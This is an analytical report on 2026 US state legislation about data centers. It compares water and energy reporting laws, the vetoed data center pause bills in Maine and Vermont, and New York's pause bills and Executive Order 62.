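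**Arizona.** The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2756* (2026) requires utilities, rather than data centers, to report twice a year. The reports must give the number of connection requests from "new extra high load factor customers" (very large users with steady demand) and the number of those connections completed. They do not have to include megawatts, so a 60 MW data center and a 1,000 MW campus would each count as one. They do not cover water.

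Regulated utilities report to the Arizona Corporation Commission, the state's utility regulator, which also decides which customers the reports cover. A public power entity with more than a million connections reports to its own governing body and writes its own definition of covered customers. After two years, either body can suspend the reports if the figures have been zero for a year. The requirement expires at the end of 2033.

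Priest calls these reports "comprehensive" in *The latest utility transparency measure may be bipartisan*, but found stakeholders divided over whether the law would achieve anything. Nick Myers, the commission's chair, said the law codified much of what the commission was already doing. The law's cost provisions may matter more. The commission can ask a utility to study what it costs to serve these customers, and can set requirements for minimum bills and contract lengths.

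**California.** Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a water reporting bill in 2025. He wrote in his veto message, quoted by the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), that he was reluctant "to impose rigid reporting requirements about operational details" without knowing how they would affect businesses and consumers. The bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Diane Papan, reintroduced it almost unchanged in 2026 as AB 2619. The Senate approved it 30 to 9, LAist reported, and it became law on 21 September, according to CalMatters' *AB 2619* (2026).

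Under AB 2619, a data center's owner or operator must give the local water supplier an estimate of its water use before applying for a business license or permit. The application to the city or county must include the same estimate, and the operator must report actual use when renewing. The text as of June, quoted in Anderson and Stellato's *Thirst for Data*, also asked for indirect use, meaning the water withdrawn to generate the data center's electricity. Indirect use can be larger than direct use. *Thirst for Data* cites estimates that US data centers consumed about 17 billion gallons directly in 2023 and 211 billion indirectly. AB 2619 also requires urban water suppliers to include data centers in their plans for shortages.

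AB 1577, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, became law on the same day but changed much more before it passed. The January version covered data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment. It would have required them to report their water use, electricity use, cooling conditions and generator fuel to the state Energy Commission every month, and the commission would have published only anonymized totals. By May, the bill required operators to report water figures to local permitting agencies and only energy figures to the commission, according to the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1577* (2026). The final law applies to data centers of 10 MW or more, according to BillTrack50's *CA AB1577* (2026), which is 20 times the original threshold.

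The two bills that failed outright, in Washington and Colorado, would have required more reporting than most of those that passed. Washington's HB 2515 would have required reports on total and peak water use, water quality permits and discharges. Colorado's SB 26-102 would have required reports on annual electricity use and on annual and peak-day water use, and would have directed the state health department to publish a compilation online.

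Neither failure is strong evidence of how legislators viewed reporting, because both bills included other requirements. Washington's would also have charged data centers a fee of half a cent per kilowatt-hour and required them to use only clean energy by 2045. Colorado's would have required them to sign utility contracts of at least 15 years and, if regulators found it feasible, to match their electricity use with renewable power hour by hour from 2031. Nebraska's reporting rules were also part of a larger bill, but the rest mostly dealt with battery storage and grid connections, and no senator voted against the bill.

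### Annual totals and hot days

Under most of these measures, data centers report their water use as an annual total, which can hide the summer peak that strains a local water system.

At Utah's threshold of 75 acre-feet a year, for example, a data center that uses water at a constant rate needs 67,000 gallons a day. Another might cool with outside air for most of the year and use all its water from June to August. It would then need about 266,000 gallons a day, four times as much, while residents are also watering their gardens. Both would report 24.4 million gallons, so they would look the same on the state's website.

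Monthly figures would show most of the difference, but not how much water was used on the worst day of a heat wave. Quarterly figures, which Virginia accepts from suppliers without monthly data, would show less. For the data center that uses water only in summer, the July to September average would be about 179,000 gallons a day, because that quarter leaves out June and includes September, when the center uses none.

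The California Institute of Technology's *State Legislative Proposals on Reporting on the Water Use of Data Centers* (2026) reviews the texts of 17 measures from 15 states as of 15 March. Eight mention peak or maximum water use. Utah's HB 76 and California's AB 1577 are among the nine that do not.

The count of eight is high because the reviewers looked for the words "peak" or "maximum" anywhere in a measure. In Virginia's SB 553, "maximum daily withdrawal" refers to the water supplier's total, not the data center's. Four others, including California's AB 2619, call for an estimated maximum before the data center opens or receives a permit. Only the Colorado and Washington bills and one of the two Pennsylvania bills would have required operators to report their actual peak.

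An advance estimate is useful because the water supplier can still refuse the project or build a larger pipe. But if the operator later reports only an annual total, as AB 2619 requires, nobody outside the company and its supplier can check whether the estimate was right. Virginia's data may partly make up for this. Suppliers there already report their highest day of the year and the month it fell in, so the state will be able to see whether deliveries to data centers were also high that month. Mike Rolband, who directs the state's Department of Environmental Quality, told the water board that the agency wants the most detailed data the law allows so it can see seasonal trends.

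New Jersey's S 3379 would require existing and new data centers to report their total and peak daily water use to the state's utility regulator twice a year, according to Anderson and Stellato. The bill was awaiting the governor's signature in June.

Opponents can also use summer peaks to argue against regulation. The Western States Water Council reported that Arizona bills to require annual audits of data centers and to cap their cooling water failed after critics said rigid water measures ignored the state's extreme seasonal heat. That objection is reasonable for a fixed cap, which a heat wave could force an operator to break, but it does not apply to a requirement to report peak use.

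Annual totals for electricity also don't show how much a data center strains the grid. Climate XChange, in a policy guide for states, recommends that data centers disclose how much their peak demand overlaps with the grid's and how flexible their demand is. A data center that can cut its use on the few afternoons a year when the grid is under the most pressure strains it much less than one that uses the same amount of electricity annually but can't cut back. Nebraska asks for "annual electricity demand" without defining it, so operators could report either a peak in megawatts or a yearly total.

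### Facility figures or totals

Figures for individual companies can reveal water use that would hardly be noticeable in a statewide total. In The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, Google's data centers used about 550 million gallons in 2025, nearly 40% of the city's total, according to Anderson and Stellato. Residents were shocked to learn this.

Utah's law partly addresses companies' objection that reporting would reveal trade secrets. It makes public how much water a facility withdraws each year but protects the details of how the operator treats and reuses that water. The yearly volume still gives competitors some idea of the facility's size, but they can usually learn as much from its building permits and the power lines that serve it.

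Publication can also help the industry. Virginia Senator Kannan Srinivasan, who sponsored SB 553, argued that secrecy hurts data centers because they have done "a lot of innovation and it doesn't show in any report." But the final law will not show that innovation either. If one data center halves its water use while another served by the same supplier expands, the supplier's total may not change, and the more efficient company gets no credit.

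A state can collect water data from suppliers and still publish it for each facility. Michigan's SB 762, pending in June, would require public water suppliers to report each data center's annual use and the utility commission to post the figures online. This would spare operators the paperwork and make it harder for them to understate their use, since the supplier reads the meter. The bill would not cover water that data centers pump from their own wells.

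### New sites or existing ones

Utah's exemption for existing data centers delays the water-use data that the law is supposed to produce. The division will not publish figures for actual withdrawals before September 2027, and will do so then only if a covered data center opened in the second half of 2026. The first full-year figures, for 2027, are due in September 2028. The state's 48 operating data centers do not have to report under the law, although their owners already know how much water they use.

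Nebraska's law covers existing data centers and set the first reporting deadline less than three months after it took effect. Virginia's law also covers existing data centers if they have an air permit. Data from these states will probably be more useful than data from Utah to a county that has to judge a proposal in the next year or two.

Estimates are only useful before construction. This is a reason to ask new projects for more information, but it does not justify exempting existing ones from reporting.

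### Penalties

Utah's maximum fine of $36,500 a year is negligible for a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a data center. If the company thought its water use was a valuable secret, it could treat the fine as a cost of keeping it. Bills in other states proposed far more:

- **South Carolina:** S 724 and H 4583 would have allowed up to $10,000 for each day a report was late, or $3.65 million over a year, and another $10,000 for false or misleading information. Both were pending in June.
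- **Illinois:** SB 2181, which failed, set fines of up to $10,000 per violation.
- **Tennessee:** HB 2392 and SB 2653 allowed $1,000 a day but capped the total at $25,000, less than Utah's maximum for a year. Both were pending in June. They would also have required a state permit to operate a data center.

In addition to the daily fine, Utah's state engineer can order an operator to comply, seek a court order if it refuses, and recover the state's legal costs if the state wins. HB 76 is weaker against false reports because its fine provision lists only missing or incomplete reports, not inaccurate ones.

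California's AB 2619 requires operators to report under penalty of perjury as part of obtaining and renewing a local license or permit. Losing permission to operate would cost a data center far more than any of the proposed fines, although a city that depends on its tax revenue may be reluctant to refuse a renewal. Nebraska's section on data centers sets no penalty for failing to report, so its legislature will have to rely on operators to cooperate or on the committee that receives the reports to notice missing ones.

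## Maine and Vermont: pause bills that met a veto

On 14 April 2026, Maine's legislature became the first in the country to pass a statewide data center pause. Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, vetoed it ten days later. She supported a pause but wanted an exemption for one project, a data center planned at a closed paper mill in Jay. Vermont's legislature left its pause bill, S.205, in committee and instead passed H.727, a set of permanent rules for large data centers. Governor Phil Scott, a Republican, vetoed H.727 on 28 May. The final text of H.727 contains no pause, although some accounts say it does.

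### How Maine's LD 307 became a pause

LD 307 reached the Maine House in January 2025 as a placeholder titled "An Act Regarding Energy, Utilities and Technology." By the public hearing on 5 February 2026, the bill proposed a council to coordinate state policy on data centers but did not yet include a pause. The Department of Energy Resources supported that version (Colan, 2026, *Testimony Before the Energy, Utilities and Technology Committee*).

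The energy committee split between two versions of the pause, both of which applied to data centers of 20 MW or more and ended on 1 November 2027. The version that passed, the Maine Legislature's *Committee Amendment "A" to H.P. 207, L.D. 307*, would have barred state agencies and municipalities from accepting applications for these data centers or issuing any approval for them. Unlike South Carolina's H 5286, it would therefore have prevented a backlog of applications from building up during the pause.

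Committee Amendment A has no exemption for projects that already hold some of their permits. A 60 MW project with local approval but no state environmental permit would have had to wait. Developers might also have been able to avoid the pause by splitting a project, because the amendment does not specify whether neighboring buildings count as one data center.

The bill would also have created a 14-member council, led by the energy commissioner, with $95,000 for outside help. Its members would have included three utility representatives, the state's public advocate, and representatives of an environmental group, a labor organization and the Wabanaki Alliance. The council would have studied electricity demand across New England, ways to protect ratepayers, environmental effects and the use of nondisclosure agreements. Its report would have been due on 1 February 2027, nine months before the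 end of the pause, so legislators could have used their 2027 session to write rules while the pause was in force. Several other states' bills would not have allowed this.

The rival version, *Committee Amendment "B" to H.P. 207, L.D. 307*, would have let the Public Utilities Commission exempt individual projects after a formal hearing. The developer would have had to already control the site and have either a grid connection agreement or the utility's written confirmation that the site had enough capacity without upgrades paid for through electricity rates. It would also have had to show that it could finance the project and that the data center would not materially raise other customers' costs or harm local water supplies. The amendment would also have frozen state incentives for data centers of 20 MW or more. The commission expected to need $201,608 for consultants to handle the exemptions.

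### The votes in Maine

The main roll calls appear in PRIA's *An Act to Establish the Maine Data Center Coordination Council*, which reproduces the bill's official history.

| Date in 2026 | Chamber | Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March | House | Accept the committee version without exemptions | 80 | 62 |
| 6 April | House | Add a floor amendment | 29 | 115 |
| 6 April | House | Send the bill to the Senate | 82 | 62 |
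| 8 April | Senate | Accept the committee version | 21 | 14 |
| 8 April | House | Enact | 83 | 66 |
| 14 April | House | Enact, after a late amendment | 79 | 62 |
| 14 April | Senate | Enact | 21 | 13 |
| 29 April | House | Override the veto | 72 | 65 |

The floor amendment that the House rejected on 6 April was probably the exemption for Jay. Lawmakers had tried to add an exemption process aimed at projects in Jay and Sanford, according to Route Fifty's *Maine governor vetoes landmark data center ban* (2026). One objection, according to Citizen Portal's summary of the debate, was that the amendment left many towns at a disadvantage. Representative Melanie Sachs, the Democrat who sponsored the bill, made the motion that brought the amendment to the floor. At least 47 of the 115 members who voted against the amendment voted for the bill later that day, so much of the opposition came from supporters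 of the pause.

The last vote on the bill took place on 14 April, according to the Maine Senate's *Roll Call #955* (2026), though some reports date its passage to the week before. *Landmark data center moratorium passes Maine Legislature* (Budion, 2026) reported on 9 April that lawmakers had given final approval, but only the House had voted to enact the bill by then. The Senate set it aside that day with other bills that needed funding, and the House amended it on 13 April. The amendment did not change the main terms, since Mills described the same threshold, end date and report deadline in her veto letter.

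Supporters argued that Maine should learn from states where data centers were built before rules were in place. Sachs wanted to keep the industry's growth from outpacing policy, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Lawmakers Pass First-in-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Before the Senate's first vote, Senator Mark Lawrence, a Democrat, told colleagues that the bill would give the state time to "absorb and understand" the potential impact.

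### The Jay project and the veto

The Androscoggin Mill in Jay had a boiler explosion in 2020 and closed in 2023. At the time, it accounted for an estimated 22% of the town's tax base, according to the Maine governor's office (*Governor Mills Signs Executive Order to Establish Maine Data Center Advisory Council*). After other plans for the site failed, the town worked for two years on a $550 million data center.

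In her veto letter (Office of the Governor of Maine, 2026), Mills called a moratorium "appropriate" given the effects of massive data centers on the environment and electricity rates in other states. But she wanted the Jay project to go ahead, and wrote that she would have signed the bill if it had included the exemption. The town, the Franklin County commissioners and the regional chamber of commerce had written to her in support of the project.

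According to the letter, the project would create more than 800 construction jobs and at least 100 permanent ones. The developer's figures were higher, at up to 1,000 and 150, according to Energy Connects' *Maine Governor Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium*. Even the governor's figure for permanent jobs is at least five times what Miller gave as typical for a data center. Neither estimate binds the developer, but the property tax would matter to Jay even if the project employed far fewer people.

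Mills also argued that the developers would avoid the harms that prompted the bill by reusing the mill's buildings, water supply and electrical equipment. This is a better reason for an exemption than the jobs, because it addresses legislators' reasons for wanting a pause. Under the rival committee version, the utilities commission could have tested much of that claim before letting the project proceed. Mills's other reassurance in the letter, that Maine's strict permitting standards would apply, is weaker because those standards cover every proposed data center in the state. If they were sufficient, Maine would not need a pause.

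An exemption would have removed much of the bill's effect. Maine had only nine data centers, and few large projects were far enough along for a pause to affect them. Besides Jay, the best-known project was at the former Loring Air Force Base in Limestone, near the Canadian border, according to Governing's *A First-of-Its-Kind State Ban Targets Energy-Hungry Data Centers* (2026). Tony McDonald, who is involved in the Jay project, said the ban would stop it.

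Sachs called the veto "simply wrong" and cited the state's Artificial Intelligence Task Force. Mills was running for the US Senate and trailing Graham Platner in the Democratic primary. Polls showed wide opposition to nearby data centers, so the veto was not an obvious way to win votes, though Jay is in her home county.

The House took up the veto on 29 April. Supporters of the pause lined the State House hallways, according to News From The States' *Despite initial support, Legislature fails to override Mills' veto*. One of them, Neal Gabler of Topsham, said there was money to be made in Jay but "it's not going to be made by the people in Jay." The Maine House of Representatives' *Roll Call No. 828V* (2026) shows that the override got 72 of the 92 votes it needed, seven fewer than the bill had received two weeks earlier. The Maine Monitor's *Jay data center can proceed* refers to votes in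 both chambers, but the bill's history lists only the House vote, which was enough to defeat the bill.

### What Maine did instead

Mills signed an executive order the same day to create the Maine Data Center Advisory Council. The council's work closely resembles what LD 307 would have required, and its report is due on 29 January 2027, three days before the bill's deadline. But the order contains no pause. The stated aim of *Executive Order 5* (Mills, 2026) is to reduce risks "without precluding or delaying responsible ongoing local efforts."

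The order also directed the energy department to begin working with the Public Utilities Commission on protecting ratepayers, without waiting for the council. The two agencies were to look for ways to make data centers pay the costs they cause, including those of power plants or lines that a utility builds for a project that later shrinks or closes. On 20 May the department asked the commission to gather information on how it handles large data centers, and the commission opened a case, according to the Maine Department of Energy Resources' *Maine Data Center Advisory Council*.

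The council has 17 members, two more than Mills first announced. They include officials from the two big utilities, an electrical workers' union, an environmental group, a construction company and the University of Maine. At the first meeting in June, co-chair Celina Cunningham said developers were interested in Maine but that the state had not yet seen "substantial development break ground," News From The States reported. The council devoted separate meetings to the environment, energy and economic development, then held two online sessions for the public. News From The States reported that most speakers had many concerns about data centers, though some residents worried about missing out on the boom.

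Maine did enact a separate law on tax incentives for data centers, LD 713. Shepherd (2026) reports in *What Maine's proposed data center rules would do* that the rules the council recommended in early December would remove several incentives developers often seek. The council's draft report calls for thorough protections and makes recommendations on the environment, energy and the economy (Budion, *In draft report, advisory council says Maine needs thorough protections*, 4 December 2026). The public can comment on the draft, and the council planned to meet again on 10 December. Its recommendations will have no legal force unless agencies or legislators adopt them.

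In November, the mill's owner submitted permit applications for the Jay project to state regulators. A day later, Governor-elect Hannah Pingree said that Jay should not be a data center "testing ground" (Valigra, 2026). LD 307 would have barred the regulators from accepting those applications until November 2027. They can now review them while the council finishes its advice, which will go to Pingree because Mills's term ends in January.

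### Vermont's pause bill stays in committee

Vermont had even less of an industry to pause. No company had proposed or built a large data center there, according to *Preparing Vermont for Data Centers*, by the Vermont Natural Resources Council, an environmental group. A utility lawyer told legislators in February that developers had begun "kicking tires or sniffing around," according to VTDigger's *Vermont plugs into the data center conversation* (2026).

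S.205 would have paused large AI data centers until July 2030. Its five sponsors were all listed as Democrats. The utility commission's study would have been due on 15 January 2027, giving legislators four annual sessions to act on it before the pause expired. According to the text from the Vermont General Assembly, the commission would have had to design a way of dividing costs that held other ratepayers harmless. LegiScan's *Comments* shows that the bill went to the Senate Finance Committee on 6 January and was still there in June.

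By then legislators had put their effort into H.727, which addressed many of the same concerns without a waiting period.

### What H.727 would have required

The final text of the Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to sustainable data center deployment* (2026) sets no date that companies must wait for before building. The bill would have taken effect on passage, and a developer could have started the approval process immediately. In *Vermont’s Approach to Regulating Data Center Siting* (2026), the bill's sponsor, Representative Laura Sibilia, described it as "neither a moratorium on data centers nor an open invitation for unchecked development." The official summary, the Vermont Office of Legislative Counsel's *H.727 (Vetoed)* (2026), describes the bill as a regulatory framework and mentions no pause.

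The original version may have added to the confusion. It would have barred anyone from preparing a site until the utility commission issued a certificate for the project. That was a permit requirement, since a developer who met the conditions could have gone ahead. The final version dropped the requirement.

In its place, a data center of 20 MW or more would have needed an electricity contract that the commission approved. The contract had to last at least ten years, set a minimum payment and include collateral in case the data center closed early. It also had to protect other customers from all costs associated with the data center, including new power plants. The commission could approve the contract only if it found, among other things, an economic benefit to Vermont and no harm to the grid's reliability.

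The data center would also have needed a permit under Act 250, Vermont's land use law. If it used water for cooling, it would have needed a sealed, recirculating system or an alternative that used no more water. It would have had to stop taking water from rivers and lakes during droughts, and it could have run fuel-burning backup generators only in emergencies.

H.727 included stronger disclosure rules than the reporting laws other states enacted. Every three months, data centers would have reported their water and energy use, including peak use per day, and what they had paid toward shared infrastructure. The reports would have been public, whereas Utah will publish only annual water totals for each facility.

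A developer might also have objected to the required annual payment into a fund for projects that reduce fossil fuel use, preferably near the data center. The payment would have equaled 60% of the data center's electricity use multiplied by a rate in Vermont's renewable energy law. A 60 MW facility running around the clock would have paid about $3.2 million a year for each cent per kilowatt-hour in that rate.

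### Scott's veto

The House passed its version of H.727 by voice vote in March. Representative Kathleen James, who chairs the House energy committee, writes in *Governor Scott's misguided data-center veto* that the Senate strengthened the bill and passed it 26–3 on 15 May, and that the House agreed to the changes five days later.

In the veto letter, reprinted in Vermont Business Magazine's *Scott vetoes data center bill H.727*, the governor argued that Vermont could already prevent harmful projects through Act 250, the utility commission, environmental permits and local zoning. He also worried about the bill's "broader message" to semiconductor plants and other manufacturers that use a lot of energy.

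The first argument is partly right. Connecticut Public (2026) reported that a company going through Act 250 would already have needed the local utility's permission to connect and would have paid for the necessary upgrades. But H.727 also covered costs beyond the connection itself, such as new power plants and the losses a utility could suffer if the data center left. The bill also required an Act 250 permit in areas where Act 250 exempts other development, which would have been unnecessary if the law already applied everywhere.

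The worry about manufacturers has less support in the bill's text. H.727 applied only to facilities providing data processing, hosting and related services, so it would not have covered a chip factory. The governor could still reasonably fear that legislators would later apply the same model to other large electricity users, but they would have needed to pass another law.

He invited legislators to start again from something closer to the House version, with substantial changes. Under that version, the commission was to reduce the risk of passing costs to other ratepayers, while the final one required full protection. The Senate also added the annual payment and the ten-year minimum contract. The final text was more lenient in a few places, though. The House would have banned data centers from adding any PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals, to the water they discharged, while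 the Senate allowed discharges that met state standards. Some representatives who voted to sustain the veto said that the final bill was worse than the House's. VPIRG, a Vermont advocacy group that had supported the bill, disputed that explanation in *The data center bill excuse you may be hearing*.

The override failed 83–52 on 29 May, with 15 members absent, according to the Vermont General Assembly's *Roll Call Vote Record* (2026). All 52 Republicans present voted with the governor. Even if all 15 absent members had voted to override, supporters would have had 98 of 150 votes, two short of the necessary two-thirds.

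### Does it help to act before the industry arrives?

Maine's vote somewhat supports the idea that a pause is easiest to pass before the industry arrives. A state with few data centers has little tax revenue from them to lose and few workers who depend on building them. Its legislators can also point to problems elsewhere without shutting down anything at home. Virginia's lawmakers, by contrast, had a large industry and its revenue to consider.

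Maine's governor vetoed a pause she otherwise supported because of an unbuilt data center in Jay. The project already had a site, a contract and some permits, and the town had lost its main employer. If there is an easy time to pass a pause, it probably ends when the first serious proposal reaches a town that wants it.

Vermont had no such proposal, and its pause bill still did not get out of committee. With no project to stop, legislators could write permanent rules before any developer needed a permit, so a pause would have given them little extra time. Having no project also made it easier for the governor to argue that existing law was adequate, because no large data center had yet tested it. Legislators also rejected a pause in South Dakota, another state without very large data centers.

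New York is the clearest exception. Its legislature passed a one-year pause in June even though many large projects were already waiting to connect to the state's grid.

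## New York: from a three-year bill to the first statewide pause

New York lawmakers wrote two pause bills in 2026, and Governor Kathy Hochul then imposed a narrower pause by executive order. The February bill would have stopped all new state and local permits for data centers of 20 MW or more for at least three years. The bill the legislature passed on 4 June shortened the pause to one year and limited it to approvals from the state's Department of Environmental Conservation, but added permanent rules on costs, energy, labor and disclosure. Executive Order 62, which Hochul signed on 14 July, applies only to data centers of 50 MW or more. As of 2 December, the June bill had not yet reached the governor.

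### The February bill

S 9144, as published by the New York State Senate, would have barred the state, its agencies and local governments from issuing new permits to site, build or open a data center that can use at least 20 MW. The Assembly had an identical bill, A 10141. The ban would have applied to pending applications as well as new ones, so even a developer with local approval and a finished state application would have had to stop.

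The bill's text makes three years the minimum length of the pause, though summaries usually describe it as the maximum. For three years after the bill took effect, the environment department could not issue its new data center regulations, and the utility commission could not order data centers to cover the full cost of serving them. The pause would have ended 90 days after both agencies had acted. Since the bill would have taken effect 30 days after becoming law, the earliest possible end was about three years and four months after the governor's signature. The bill set no latest end date, so slow regulators could have prolonged the pause indefinitely.

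The long wait would at least have let regulators finish a study before writing rules, the reverse of the order in Georgia's HB 1059. The environment department would have prepared a generic environmental impact statement, which examines a whole class of projects rather than a single one. It could not publish the final version until 18 months after the bill became law, and it first had to take comments for 120 days and hold a hearing in each of nine regions. Regulators would then have had well over a year to turn the findings into rules.

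The bill's disclosure terms were part of the study. The impact statement had to give the number, size and location of data centers, the sources and daily amounts of their cooling water, each center's pollution, and noise levels up to half a mile from the property line. The bill did not require operators to report any of this, so the department would probably have had to collect it from permit files, utilities and companies willing to answer.

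One of the bill's findings attributes most of a 13% national rise in household electricity rates in 2025 to data centers. The MIT and EPRI studies do not support an effect that large, though both cover earlier years. Food & Water Watch, which supported the bill, argued more broadly in *NY Legislators Introduce Strongest Data Center Moratorium Bill in the Country* that the state needed time to understand the industry's cumulative effects and set enforceable standards. In December 2025, more than 50 New York groups called for a full moratorium.

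### The bill that passed in June

Senator Kristen Gonzalez, a Democrat who chairs the Senate's technology committee, introduced the replacement, S 10642, on 1 June, combining several measures in one bill. Assembly Speaker Carl Heastie said the next day that "we intend to pass it," according to Bloomberg Government's *New York Lawmakers on Track to Halt Data Center Construction*, which also reported that Democrats wanted to address voters' concerns before the November election. The Senate passed the bill 44–16 and the Assembly 102–39 on 4 June, in the last hours of the session, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026).

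Under the New York State Senate's *responsible data center development act* (2026), the environment department could not issue any permit, registration, license or other approval to a data center with a peak demand of 20 MW or more until one year after the act took effect. Local governments could still issue theirs. The act exempts renewals and modifications of existing approvals, and any data center that has begun construction by the day it takes effect.

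The one-year pause starts the day the bill becomes law, so if Hochul waits, it starts later but still lasts a year. Michigan's proposed pause, by contrast, grew shorter with every month of delay. Waiting also gives developers more time to get permits and break ground, which would exempt them from the pause.

Most of the bill concerns what happens after the year ends. Utilities and water suppliers would have to put large data centers in a separate customer class and divide the cost of serving them only among its members. The commission could not approve other changes to a utility's rates unless the proposal included the new class, and all utilities would have to put it in place by 1 June 2030.

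The commission would also have to charge large data centers for any increase they cause in energy market prices. This could protect ratepayers, since a large new customer can raise the price of power for everyone and ordinary connection charges do not cover that cost. The charge would be hard to calculate because the commission would have to estimate the effect every year, and economists disagree even on whether data centers raise or lower prices.

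The energy rules cover much smaller facilities. Every data center with a peak load of 5 MW or more would have to get a third of its electricity from renewable sources from 2030, two-thirds from 2035 and 90% from 2040. A 60 MW facility running around the clock would need about 175 million kilowatt-hours of renewable electricity in 2030. Burns (2026) reported in *Behind the New York data center pause is legislation* that the bill could affect existing data centers. The state would also set efficiency goals for data centers as small as 1 MW, and those already operating would have two years to comply.

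Developers of data centers of 5 MW or more would have to pay construction workers the prevailing wage, the rate New York requires on public works, unless they had a project agreement with a building trades union. They would also have to use apprentices and buy American iron and steel. New data centers of 20 MW or more would pay for heat pumps, solar panels and batteries for local residents, and for shared projects such as drinking water systems and broadband.

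### Disclosure in the June bill

The June bill would make some nondisclosure agreements pointless, although it does not ban them. Before the environment department could approve a large data center, the operator would have to hold a public hearing in the host community at its own expense. At least 30 days before the hearing, the operator would have to publish the exact location, detailed explanations of the expected energy use, water use and wastewater, and every state and local incentive it had received or applied for. Nebraska's law also covers subsidies, but operators there report them after the fact.

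The hearing must take place at least three months before the department issues an approval. This gives residents time to influence the state's decision, but the bill does not require the hearing to come before local votes, so a town board could rezone the land before the developer has published anything.

The bill would also require the environment department to report on the whole industry, including its electricity and water use, its subsidies and the discounted power it receives. The pause would end after 12 months, but the final report would not be due until 18 months after the bill became law, so the department could resume issuing permits up to six months before it finished the report. The state would still have some new protections by then, because the hearing requirement and the new customer class do not depend on the report.

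### How Executive Order 62 works

Governor Hochul did not sign or veto the bill in July. She decided to act alone, Hughes (2026) reported in *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State*. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner, a member of the administration called the legislation complicated and said an order was the fastest way to act while talks with legislators continued.

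The order directs the Department of Environmental Conservation to set aside applications for discretionary permits to build or expand a data center that uses or could use at least 50 MW. Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026), a law firm's summary for clients, says the definition includes a group of facilities on the same or adjoining sites. A developer therefore cannot avoid the pause by building two 30 MW data centers next to each other.

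A permit is discretionary if officials have to judge the project and can refuse it or attach conditions. Officials must grant other approvals, called ministerial, to anyone who meets the stated requirements. According to Hodgson Russ' *Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S.*, the department can still process registrations and let a data center operate under an existing general permit for water discharges. A large data center with low emissions and a public water supply might therefore avoid the pause. The June bill would close this gap because it covers every form of approval from the department.

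The pause does not apply to applications that the department had determined to be complete before the order. An application is complete when officials formally accept that they have the information they need to review the project. The exemption therefore depends partly on how fast the department worked, so if two developers applied on the same day, one could be exempt and the other paused.

Data centers used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or research, including quantum computing and biomedical work, are also exempt. The pause does not affect local or federal permits, or state permits already issued. A developer that already has its permits can therefore start building during the pause, so ABC11's *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026) overstated its effect by reporting that no large data centers can be built.

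The order lets the department ask applicants in writing whether their project involves a data center, to stop developers from describing one as something else. In *New York Imposes One-Year Moratorium On Data Center Construction*, Kosek and Lee (2026) argue that this significantly extends the order's reach, because the department can require an answer before it treats any application as complete. They also note that the order does not mention permit renewals for projects under construction, and advise developers to ask the department how it will handle those renewals.

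### When the pause ends

The order sets no end date for the pause, which lasts until the Department of Public Service, which works with the state's utility commission, submits a final generic environmental impact statement and a statement of its findings. The governor's announcement, reprinted in WebWire's *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers Launched*, promised a pause of "up to one year."

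Lawyers disagree about whether that document has a deadline. Foley & Lardner found no fixed deadline in the order, and Davis Polk tells clients that incomplete applications are on hold "for an indefinite period." Linklaters (2026) describes a one-year pause. Kosek and Lee write that the department must submit the final statement within 12 months, but also that this is only a target.

Permitting would resume only when the department finishes the statement, whether or not it has a 12-month deadline. The pause could therefore last longer than 12 months, or end sooner if the department works quickly.

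### The bills and the order compared

| | February bill | June bill | Executive Order 62 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size threshold | 20 MW | 20 MW | 50 MW |
| What it stops | All new state and local permits | Any approval from the environment department | Discretionary permits from the environment department |
| Projects exempt | None with permits still pending | Those that have begun construction | Applications complete before the order |
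| Uses exempt | None | Research at facilities controlled by public research institutions | Manufacturing, research, education and medical care |
| End of pause | At least three years, then 90 days after new rules | One year after taking effect | When the state submits the final impact statement and findings |
| Study | Final version after at least 18 months | Final version within 18 months | Officials expect about one year |
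| Who pays for the grid | Commission orders after at least three years | Separate customer class for large data centers | State to consider a grid fund and other charges |
| Disclosure | Facts collected in the impact statement | Power, water and incentives published before a hearing | Guidance for local negotiations |
| Position in early December | Replaced by the June bill | Passed; on its way to the governor on 2 December | In force |

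### A 30 MW project and a 60 MW project

Suppose a developer applied in September 2026 for a discretionary state air permit for a 30 MW data center. The order does not apply, so the environment department can review the application as usual. If Hochul signs the June bill in December, before the department has issued the permit, the developer will have to wait until December 2027 and hold a public hearing. If the developer gets the permit and starts building before Hochul signs, the pause will not apply, but the new electricity rates and the renewable energy rule will.

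A developer who builds a 30 MW data center and later adds another 30 MW would probably come under the pause, because the order covers expansions of data centers that can use 50 MW. Foley & Lardner warn that projects designed to stay just under 50 MW also face a risk, since a compromise between Hochul and the legislature could bring back the 20 MW threshold.

A 60 MW project is large enough to fall under the order, but it would be exempt if the department had determined its application to be complete on 1 July. The department could then finish its review and could still refuse the permit. If the determination had come on 15 July, the application would be on hold. The exemption appears to apply to each application separately, so a project with a complete air permit application and an incomplete water permit application would still be held up by the latter.

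The June bill is stricter for the 60 MW project because it has no exemption for complete applications. The project would have to wait another year if Hochul signed the bill before the department issued the permit, but it could continue if the developer already had the permit and had begun construction. The February bill would have stopped the project at both the state and local levels.

### The projects waiting for power

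The order cites data center requests for nearly 12 GW of power that were in the queue in May 2026 at the New York Independent System Operator, which runs the state's grid. More than 8 GW of that had entered the queue in 2025. Twelve gigawatts would supply 200 data centers of 60 MW each.

In the short term, the pause affects far less than the 12 GW in the queue. Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) valued the halted development at $10 billion. The Oracle and OpenAI project in Saline Township, Michigan, alone costs $7 billion, so the $10 billion estimate can include only a small part of the queue. Most of the queue is probably projects that are years from construction or will never be built.

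New York has more than 130 data centers, according to Foley & Lardner, but few are hyperscale. Thompson Hine's *New York Hits Pause on Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) points out that developers have plenty of other places to build in the region. New York has less industry to lose than Virginia, but a pause in one state may do little to reduce demand on the northeastern grid.

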